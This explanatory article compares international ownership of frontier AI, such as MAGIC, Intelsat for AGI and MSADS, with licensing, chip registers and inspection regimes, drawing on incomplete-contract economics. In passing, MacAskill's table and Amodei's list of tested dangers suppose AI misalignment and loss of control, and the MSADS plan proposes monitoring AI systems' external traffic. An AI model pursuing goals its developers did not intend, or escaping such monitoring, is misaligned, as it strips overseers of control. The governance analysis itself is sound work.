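# International ownership or international inspection of frontier AI

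## What would be owned or inspected, and what ownership means in economics

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A handful of companies, most of them American, train these models in very large data centres. Proposals for governing frontier AI internationally fall into two broad groups. Under international ownership, several states would jointly hold the control rights over the computing hardware, or over the project that trains the models. Under licensing and inspection, the work would stay in private or national hands. With licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission, given on stated conditions, to train or release a model. With inspection, outsiders check, on site or remotely, whether a developer or a state follows the rules.

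Comparing international ownership with international inspection requires knowing what could be owned or inspected, and what an owner can do that a regulator with good inspectors cannot. Economists have studied the powers of owners since the 1980s, mostly with coal mines and prisons in mind.

### What a training run uses

A developer trains a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, computers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading developer.

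Both stages run on AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on the industry. "Compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it does. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months.

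Chips and buildings are ordinary property, and they are hard to hide at this scale. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) is based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and a site's power is sometimes inferred from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An outsider with no right of entry can therefore learn roughly how big a site is. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since one facility can run many jobs in parallel or serve several customers.

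The remaining inputs are harder to own and inspect. An owner can employ researchers but cannot stop them resigning. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them, and they change how much capability a given amount of hardware can produce. Epoch AI describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. The weights produced by the training run have a legal owner, but they are stored in a computer file, and anyone who steals a copy has the model. For these reasons, both ownership and inspection schemes usually start from compute.

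### Where the compute is, and who holds it

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is widening. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is nearer 18% when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because Chinese operators depend more on weaker chips. Epoch could make these estimates from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Smuggling makes China's total less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the range runs from 290,000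 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI tracks 96 large data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The table lists four of the biggest and, for comparison, a Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one H100 chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
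| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The Huawei site has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute, so a rule based on megawatts would treat the two sites very differently from a rule based on operations. Large sites are also only part of the total. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its map covered 44% of global AI compute, and the project had not yet charted the rest.

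Epoch AI estimates that the computing power new chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. States that wanted to own most of the world's frontier hardware would be dealing with a few companies, all under the jurisdiction of one government. Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers also show that industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025.

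The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for December 2025 put the compute available to OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at just under a million and SpaceXAI at 615,000. Together they had 6.1 million, just under two-fifths of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. These laboratories also use much of their compute for things other than large training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute was used to serve users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 was used for experiments rather than final training runs.

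Joint ownership of such hardware is already common among investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions outside parties with stakes in some of xAI's data centres and in Hyperion, a site Meta is building. Having states as the partners would be new, and it raises the question of what they would get for their money.

### Ownership as the right to decide what the contract left out

In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one firm ever buys another when it could simply sign a contract with it. Hart (2017) retells their answer in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every event, so someone must have the right to decide how an asset is used where the contract doesn't settle it. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right, and on their account, owning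 an asset means holding that right.

In Hart's example, a power plant sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract that specifies the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and it is hard to predict which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal costs the plant more to burn and the mine less to dig, and the contract may entitle the mine to supply it. The two sides can renegotiate, but the plant's only alternative is to haul coal from somewhere else at great expense, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

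Economists call it hold-up when one party has sunk money into something that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party takes advantage of this. Much of the harm comes before any dispute. For example, a plant owner who expects hold-up may build at an equal distance from several mines to avoid depending on one of them, and pay more for transport from then on.

Buying the mine beforehand solves the plant's problem, because the plant's owner can then order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine, because she needs permission to try them and must expect the new owner to take part of the gain. The purchase also does little good if she is irreplaceable because, as Hart points out, she could then demand a huge rise in salary for changing the coal, whoever owned the mine.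 States that bought a data centre would be in much the same position if they did not win over the people who know how to train a frontier model in it.

Hold-up could arise under either kind of AI regime. If ten countries pay for a data centre in an eleventh, they cannot move it once it is built, and the host controls the power supply, the visas and the police. A private developer under a licensing regime faces a similar risk from the licensing authority. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle represents $35 billion of capital, and a company that has already spent that much is badly placed to refuse new licence conditions.

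### What the parties can see and what they can prove

Even a better contract may not help, because sometimes the parties can describe what they want well enough but could not prove afterwards whether they had got it. Economists call a fact observable if the parties themselves can see it, and verifiable if a party could prove it to a court or another outsider. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply this distinction to prisons. In their model, the government and the prison's manager can both see how hard the manager works at cutting costs and how much the prison's quality suffers. Neither can prove it to anyone else, so no enforceable contract can depend on it.

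METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take METR's word. A treaty could require companies to show such evidence to at least a panel of judges or officials. It could do less to resolve disagreements about what the evidence means, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for the people who had seen it.

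In theory, a contract can get around this problem. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that it can include a game that makes it costly to lie about an observable fact. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces her cost of supplying coal. If the power plant challenges the figure as too high, she pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she accepts, she shows that she overstated her cost, since she would otherwise lose money at that price, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine instead. With fully rational players, the manager tells the truth from the start, and nobody needs to own anything to get that result. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and takes this as a sign that people are less rational than the theory requires. An AI treaty that relied on such a game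 would have no known precedent.

### A regulation is also an incomplete contract

The theory can apply to licensing and inspection, even though they rest on rules more than on contracts. Hart and colleagues say in a footnote that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract between the government and the company it regulates, and vice versa.

AI already has examples. When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and the amount of pretraining was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. According to Epoch AI, developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, data generated by other models and similar methods, and legal frameworks often fail to count the compute these use. Developers did not have to break any rule to make this change. A newer proposal has the same weakness. In November 2026 Jakub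 Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit based on loss alone while using reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

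Inspectors would not have helped in either case, because there was no violation to find. The two arrangements differ in who decides once the gap appears. Under a licence, the developer decides until the authority manages to change the terms, while under international ownership the member states decide, if they can agree. The distinction is not sharp, because a licensing authority can reserve a general power to halt any run it considers dangerous, which gives it part of the residual control without owning any chips.

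### Four questions

"Control of frontier AI" can mean owning the chips, running the training, having the power to forbid a training run, or having the right to inspect. A different party can hold each of these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's users may be far from where it is located, because customers can use many of the largest systems remotely through cloud services. Legal ownership can also be separate from control. Hart and colleagues write that if a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to operate it for some years, the company has the residual control rights for those years.

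According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic uses it. If a consortium of states bought the site while Anthropic was training a model there, and honoured the lease, Anthropic would still choose what to train, and the consortium would have no more right to watch than SpaceXAI had. If SpaceXAI instead kept the site and a treaty let inspectors in, they could see how many chips were running and, with enough access, what the chips were running. They could not order a different run or stop the current one unless the treaty also gave someone the power to forbid it.

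The most ambitious form of ownership is an exclusive project, which its members own jointly while forbidding frontier training anywhere else. The same body would control the chips and the training and have the power to forbid training elsewhere. It would still need inspectors, because the ban would apply to data centres that the project does not own.

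## The case for international ownership

Advocates' first argument for international ownership is that it would end the race between developers. A laboratory that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that slows down its own companies may fall behind a rival state. If one body did all the frontier training, it would have no competitors. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946.

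*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) applied the idea to AI, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. The philosopher William MacAskill has since published a more detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Both proposals rely on much the same claims about what a single owner could do.

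### What a single owner could do

An owner with no competitors can pause development. MAGIC's designers think it is too late to check a model once it is finished, because dangerous abilities can appear during training, so someone has to watch the run and be able to abort it. They conclude that all such training must happen in one central facility. That doesn't quite follow, since a licensing authority could also have the power to halt a run. But an owner doesn't have to justify stopping, so it can act on its own staff's unease, even when the evidence would never persuade a court. MAGIC would begin by building provably safe models that match existing ones, then slowly make them more capable, stopping whenever it could not show that they were safe.

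MacAskill thinks the pause would matter most during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In his view, being able to stop then for even a few months at a time would be hugely valuable. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, gives one reason. Once AI systems can do research, far more labour is available for safety work, so a month's delay at that point allows more safety work than a month's delay now.

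A single owner could also guard the model weights better. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs. Keeping out a hostile state takes level four or five, which can mean intrusive vetting, cramped windowless offices and a ban on personal devices. Such rules slow research and put off recruits, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless its competitors must do the same, a problem that a monopolist doesn't have. However, a government could impose the same rules on all its private developers at once. Both Belfield and MacAskill also accept that secrets would be harder to keep in a project with many member states than in a national one.

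Joint owners could share the benefits widely. MAGIC's designers expect its first products to be scientific and medical findings, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country. MacAskill would give even non-members cheap access to models and a share of the equity, provided they stopped frontier training. He thinks this would be fairer and give them less reason to steal the weights or cut corners on safety to keep up.

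The last claim is that joint ownership would stop any one state or company from holding decisive power. MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than any one of them alone. This is a good argument against a project run by one government, but it is weaker against private development. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* judges a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over by force. A project run by a group of governments has no government above it with those powers.

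Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. He ranks private development above a national project on four criteria, including resistance to misuse. So if allies set up a joint project and the United States later took it over, the result could be worse than leaving AI with the companies.

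### Projects that would restrict outside training

Most of these advantages depend on the project being exclusive. If a jointly owned laboratory still had competitors, it would fall behind them if it paused. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that proposals for an international project to manage AI risks generally require all frontier development to take place inside it. The proposals differ in how they would prevent development elsewhere.

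Hausenloy and colleagues propose a global moratorium. Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released. The members would also track chips and refuse to export them to states that did not comply. The project would occupy one very secure site, cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms could let small runs produce dangerous models, and would respond by lowering the limit. They also concede that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They leave aside whether states would agree to the moratorium.

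Belfield's plan relies on controlling the supply of chips instead of a ban. The United States, its allies and leading companies would form a partnership, order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train a pilot model. If that went well, chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership. Once the partnership had finished training, it would pass the chips on to licensed companies and agencies. Private developers could still train models, but on hardware a generation old. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies who share the cost. He also notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

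The US government would probably make the decisions in this partnership, and its allies would have a right to be consulted and to leave. In Grossman and Hart's sense of ownership, the United States would be the owner and the allies would be investors. China would stay outside, since Belfield considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable. The race would therefore continue between two blocs, and the hope is that the allied bloc would have a big enough lead to take its time.

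A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would centralise the use of frontier models as well as their training. It argues that developers increasingly get more out of a model by running many copies or letting it reason for longer, and that they can spread this work over many sites. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few remote facilities and monitor everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world. Outsiders could still do research below a compute threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. Over time, member states would get back more of the compute for approved uses.

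Such an organisation would be very powerful, so MSADS gives its members ways to stop it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch facilities off remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could attack them with missiles, and the remote locations are meant to limit casualties. The low threshold makes it hard for a few governments to shield a dangerous project. It also creates a new hold-up problem, because a minority that can shut down most of the world's frontier compute can demand concessions on other issues.

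### Projects that would add a laboratory

Some plans for joint ownership would leave everyone else free to train their own models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (University of Oxford AI governance programme, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and hardware but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The United States and China would not take part. The aim is to give members an alternative to either depending on American or Chinese models, which their suppliers could withdraw, or doing without them.

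The blueprint argues that these countries already have much of what they need. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027 with at least 100,000 AI chips each, or around half a million in total, compared with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents available to OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these countries can't match American spending for now, but point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of those researchers moved to American companies long ago, so the partnership would have to lure them home.

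The arguments about racing and pausing don't carry over to this plan. A successful partnership would add one more developer at the frontier and one more set of weights to steal. It could still share benefits among its members and act as a counterweight to the two leading states. Its proponents also hope that a responsible laboratory would attract scarce researchers and push other laboratories to behave better.

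The label "CERN for AI" covers both kinds of project. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members jointly pay for machines that would strain the budget of any one of them. According to a reply, written with Claude, to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute has catalogued 14 prominent proposals. The label stretches a long way:

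- Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) uses it for a single facility that would take over frontier training runs, which makes it close to MAGIC.
- Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a pooled civilian effort that would become the leading developer over time.
- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) takes CERN as a model for a safety research project. A separate public-private partnership would spread access to advanced AI.
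- Chatham House, a London think tank, asks whether the CERN model could help countries cooperate on AI governance without the usual politics.

In Europe, "CERN for AI" has become the name of an industrial plan. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for one, and the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tried to work out what it should be. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticises earlier proposals for dealing only with AI in science and universities. It calls for an institute that produces world-leading trustworthy models and wins Europe a share of the market. The centre's main report, *CERN for AI*, sets a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. For comparison, the Oxford blueprint puts OpenAI's Stargate project at more than $100 billion a year. *Building CERN for AI* bases the institute's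 design on ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving its programme managers a lot of freedom, so the institute would not work much like CERN despite its name.

The table shows how far the main plans would restrict other developers.

| Plan | What the members would jointly control | Frontier training by others |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One secure facility and its models | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations |
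| MSADS | Most frontier compute, for training and use | Illegal above a threshold that falls over time |
| Intelsat for AGI | Data centres, models and intellectual property | Needs the project's approval above 10²⁷ operations |
| Allied partnership | Training clusters, with the United States deciding | Legal, but mostly on older chips |
| Bridge-power partnership | Pooled data centres, data and models | No new limits |

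### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it launched its first satellite a year later, reached every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade. Intelsat also changed the technology. The telephone company AT&T had planned satellites in lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and suited traffic between rich countries. The US government wanted to reach the developing world, so it pushed Intelsat to use satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and need much simpler stations.

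Intelsat's joint owners steered satellite technology away from what the market would have built, but under easier conditions than joint owners of AI would face. Governments had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled every American launcher, whereas private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips. AI also matters much more to armies than Intelsat's satellites did, so states have more reason to keep it to themselves.

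MacAskill's version would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the chip industry depends on them. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but would not be a founder, in the hope that China might then join later. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, as the project needed money for new training runs, but companies would get no votes. The United States could make everyday decisions alone but would need allied support for major ones, such as when to release a model.

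Members would agree to train models above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and to let the project check that these models could not do much to automate AI research. This is less strict than the ban on all outside frontier training that MacAskill describes elsewhere in the same note, and it amounts to a licence, with inspections, inside an ownership scheme. The reasoning is that some abilities, such as forecasting, help society deal with risk, so the project should restrict only the most dangerous ones. The project could change the threshold, which at present would restrict nobody, since the largest run in Epoch AI's records used half as many operations.

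Non-members that kept to the limit could buy access to AI models and products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from trade in AI. A permanent treaty would replace the provisional founding treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI forward, even though the plan is meant to slow development down. He thinks a long lead is worth it, because it would let the project stop at the moments that mattered. If the lead turned out smaller than he hopes, or the members could not agree to use it, the project would have brought AGI forward without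 gaining the time to stop.

He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by 2030, which would make cost-sharing attractive even to the United States. Other forecasts are far lower. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, which would grow to about $38 billion by 2030 at their rate of 2.4 times a year. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle already represents nearly that much capital, so the biggest companies would not need governments to pay for a run at that price.

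Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill worries that the American government might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI, so the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. He suspects the United States would refuse this, and in the newsletter version he offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

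The founders would also split control of the weights, if that proves technically feasible, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In practice, the project would encrypt the weights and divide up the key. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the key *k* becomes the constant term of a random polynomial of degree five:

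f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Any six founders can combine their points to determine the polynomial and recover *k*. Five founders would learn nothing about the key from their points, because for every possible key there is a polynomial that passes through all five. The United States could not recover the key alone, but any six of the other eight founders could recover it without the United States. The method protects weights in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a host state that took over a working data centre might still be able to copy them.

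MacAskill's table, slightly shortened below, compares an international project with three alternatives. "Misalignment" means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Drawbacks of an international project |
|---|---|---|
| Private enterprise with regulation | A monopoly on developing AGI is more likely, so there may be less racing and more time to deal with misalignment and other dangers. Governments would be more involved, which could improve security. | It is more centralised, which could lead to concentration and abuse of power, and to less innovation. |
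| US government project | It limits the power of any one country, is more legitimate and is more likely to share benefits. It may have a larger lead. | It is more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind or make dangerous mistakes. More actors could make secrets harder to keep. |
| UN-led project | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. | It is less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

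The main advantage of international ownership over regulated private enterprise is that it creates a monopoly, though a government could also create one by licensing a single private developer and refusing everyone else. Unlike a licensed private monopoly, joint ownership gives several countries a say in how the monopolist behaves. MacAskill only tentatively favours an international project. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve misalignment.

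### The company that does the work

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has one sentence on management, which says the organisation will contract one or more companies to develop AGI. The members would choose the company, own what it produced, set limits on the values it trained into the model and decide when to release the model. But the company's staff would choose the data, design the experiments and interpret the results, and they would usually be the first to know if something had gone wrong.

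The original Intelsat had a similar arrangement. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system for its first 15 years. The members agreed to take over the management themselves in a treaty that came into force in 1973, and the transition lasted until 1979. COMSAT bought its satellites from competing suppliers, but an AI project would have only a handful of companies to choose from. It would face Hart's problem of the irreplaceable manager, because it could lose the lead that justified the scheme if it replaced a company partway through.

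Nationalising the companies might not help, because their researchers could leave. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, since the US government would have to pay trillions of dollars or fight the owners in court. He expects that a joint project would need the companies' willing cooperation and would therefore let them profit from frontier AI. The project's members could hire two companies and use each to check the other's work, though the two would be competing for the next contract.

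## The case for licensing and inspection

An international project would probably have to hire one of the existing AI companies to do the work. Supporters of licensing and inspection would instead keep the companies separately owned and hold every developer to the same rules. Governments would then not need to buy any of the companies or persuade rivals to merge.

The forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging the leading laboratories would be far harder than founding a new institution. It says that the chief executives have too much ego and that even Mistral, already generations behind the frontier, would resist joining a consortium. By comparison, the European Union fairly smoothly set up its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act.

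Under licensing, separate companies also keep competing. A laboratory can try a research idea that its rivals think hopeless without needing a dozen governments to approve the budget. A developer that owns its models keeps most of the reward for improving them, like the manager of Hart's coal mine before the power plant buys it. Licensing adds costs, but Belfield expects them to be a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. When he wrote in 2024, only a few companies could do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

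Licensing also separates the power to build a model from the power to forbid it, whereas an exclusive project would hold both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and wants checks on both. Licensing alone would not spread power very widely, since a few companies own most of the compute, but those companies would still have competitors and a regulator.

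### From registered chips to a released model

Belfield bases his regime on duties that governments had begun to impose by 2024, such as reporting large training runs to the authorities. The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly made a similar case in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the website Just Security in November 2026. They argue that rules can constrain both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can check.

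A full regime would start with a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number, and manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. Whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyers. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the registered chips had disappeared, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sampling would not find chips that were never registered. Owners of large data centres would also have to report their sites and any very large jobs they ran for foreign customers.

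The next requirement would be permission to train, which could be introduced in stages. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before a run above about 10²⁶ operations. The run for Grok 4 used five times that. Later, the developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. The case would cover the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing. Eventually, each run might need a regulator's approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do.

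Belfield's scheme relies on compute because a regulator can know the size of a training run beforehand, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training. He accepts that the scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could spread training over many sites.

Independent evaluators would test the model during training and again before release. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards, or refuse permission to release it.

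Amodei, writing in June 2026, would begin binding regulation with mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold. He takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model, and his list of measures does not include a licence to train. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency would run them, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only because of one of these dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. Since this veto applies to deployment, it might give the government less control over a model that a company trained and kept for its own research.

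Amodei also writes that, in Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Any detailed rulebook would share this problem, and a law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

After release, developers would have to report serious incidents promptly, so the definition of a serious incident matters a great deal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the European law's definition was written for AI systems and fits the frontier models underneath them poorly. An incident that did no physical damage could therefore fall outside the duty to report. The European Commission has partly closed this gap by stating in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. Its interpretation carries weight because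 it alone enforces the rules on models. This is a small example of a regulator filling in an incomplete contract without owning the developers.

National authorities would enforce the regime. They could halt an undeclared run, penalise the laboratory and the data centre, and stop the company from buying more chips. The US government already has some power of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, as Goldstein (2026) reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Two of America's most capable models were offline worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. If licences had published conditions, a company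 would at least know in advance what could get its model withdrawn, although the same government would issue the licences.

### Belfield's agency and the supply of chips

A government may go easy on its own companies, and other governments will suspect that it does. Belfield therefore proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies met them, and help countries share in the benefits of AI.

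Belfield would let the agency grow out of work that governments already do together. National AI safety institutes would test the same models and compare their methods, and the methods they agreed on would become standards. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. It would then try out remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors into data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

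Protecting trade secrets is one reason to go slowly. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared that inspectors would learn too much. Belfield suggests that AI inspectors visit only the largest sites, where they could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

An international agency could also leave the data centres to national inspectors and check the inspectors instead. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. This would be less intrusive, but the agency would depend on each national authority for accurate information about any particular site. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give the overseers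 more power. A network of safety institutes would audit models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a still stricter agreement, set out in its *Summary* (2026). According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify many such agreements without speculative new technology.

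Belfield's main sanction is cutting off the supply of chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members restrict exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. His Secure Chips Agreement would similarly restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. A country that wanted them would have to regulate its developers to the AI agency's standards and let the agency check. If the country broke the rules, sales would stop until it complied again.

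Two features of the chip market make it plausible to enforce the rules by cutting off a state's chip supply. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or less, so a state can't protect itself by stockpiling. The supply chain is also concentrated. Nuclear exporters control civilian goods that could also help make weapons, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Those countries would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercut their rules as tax havens undercut other countries' taxes. A cut-off would work slowly, though, because the chips a state had already bought would keep running.

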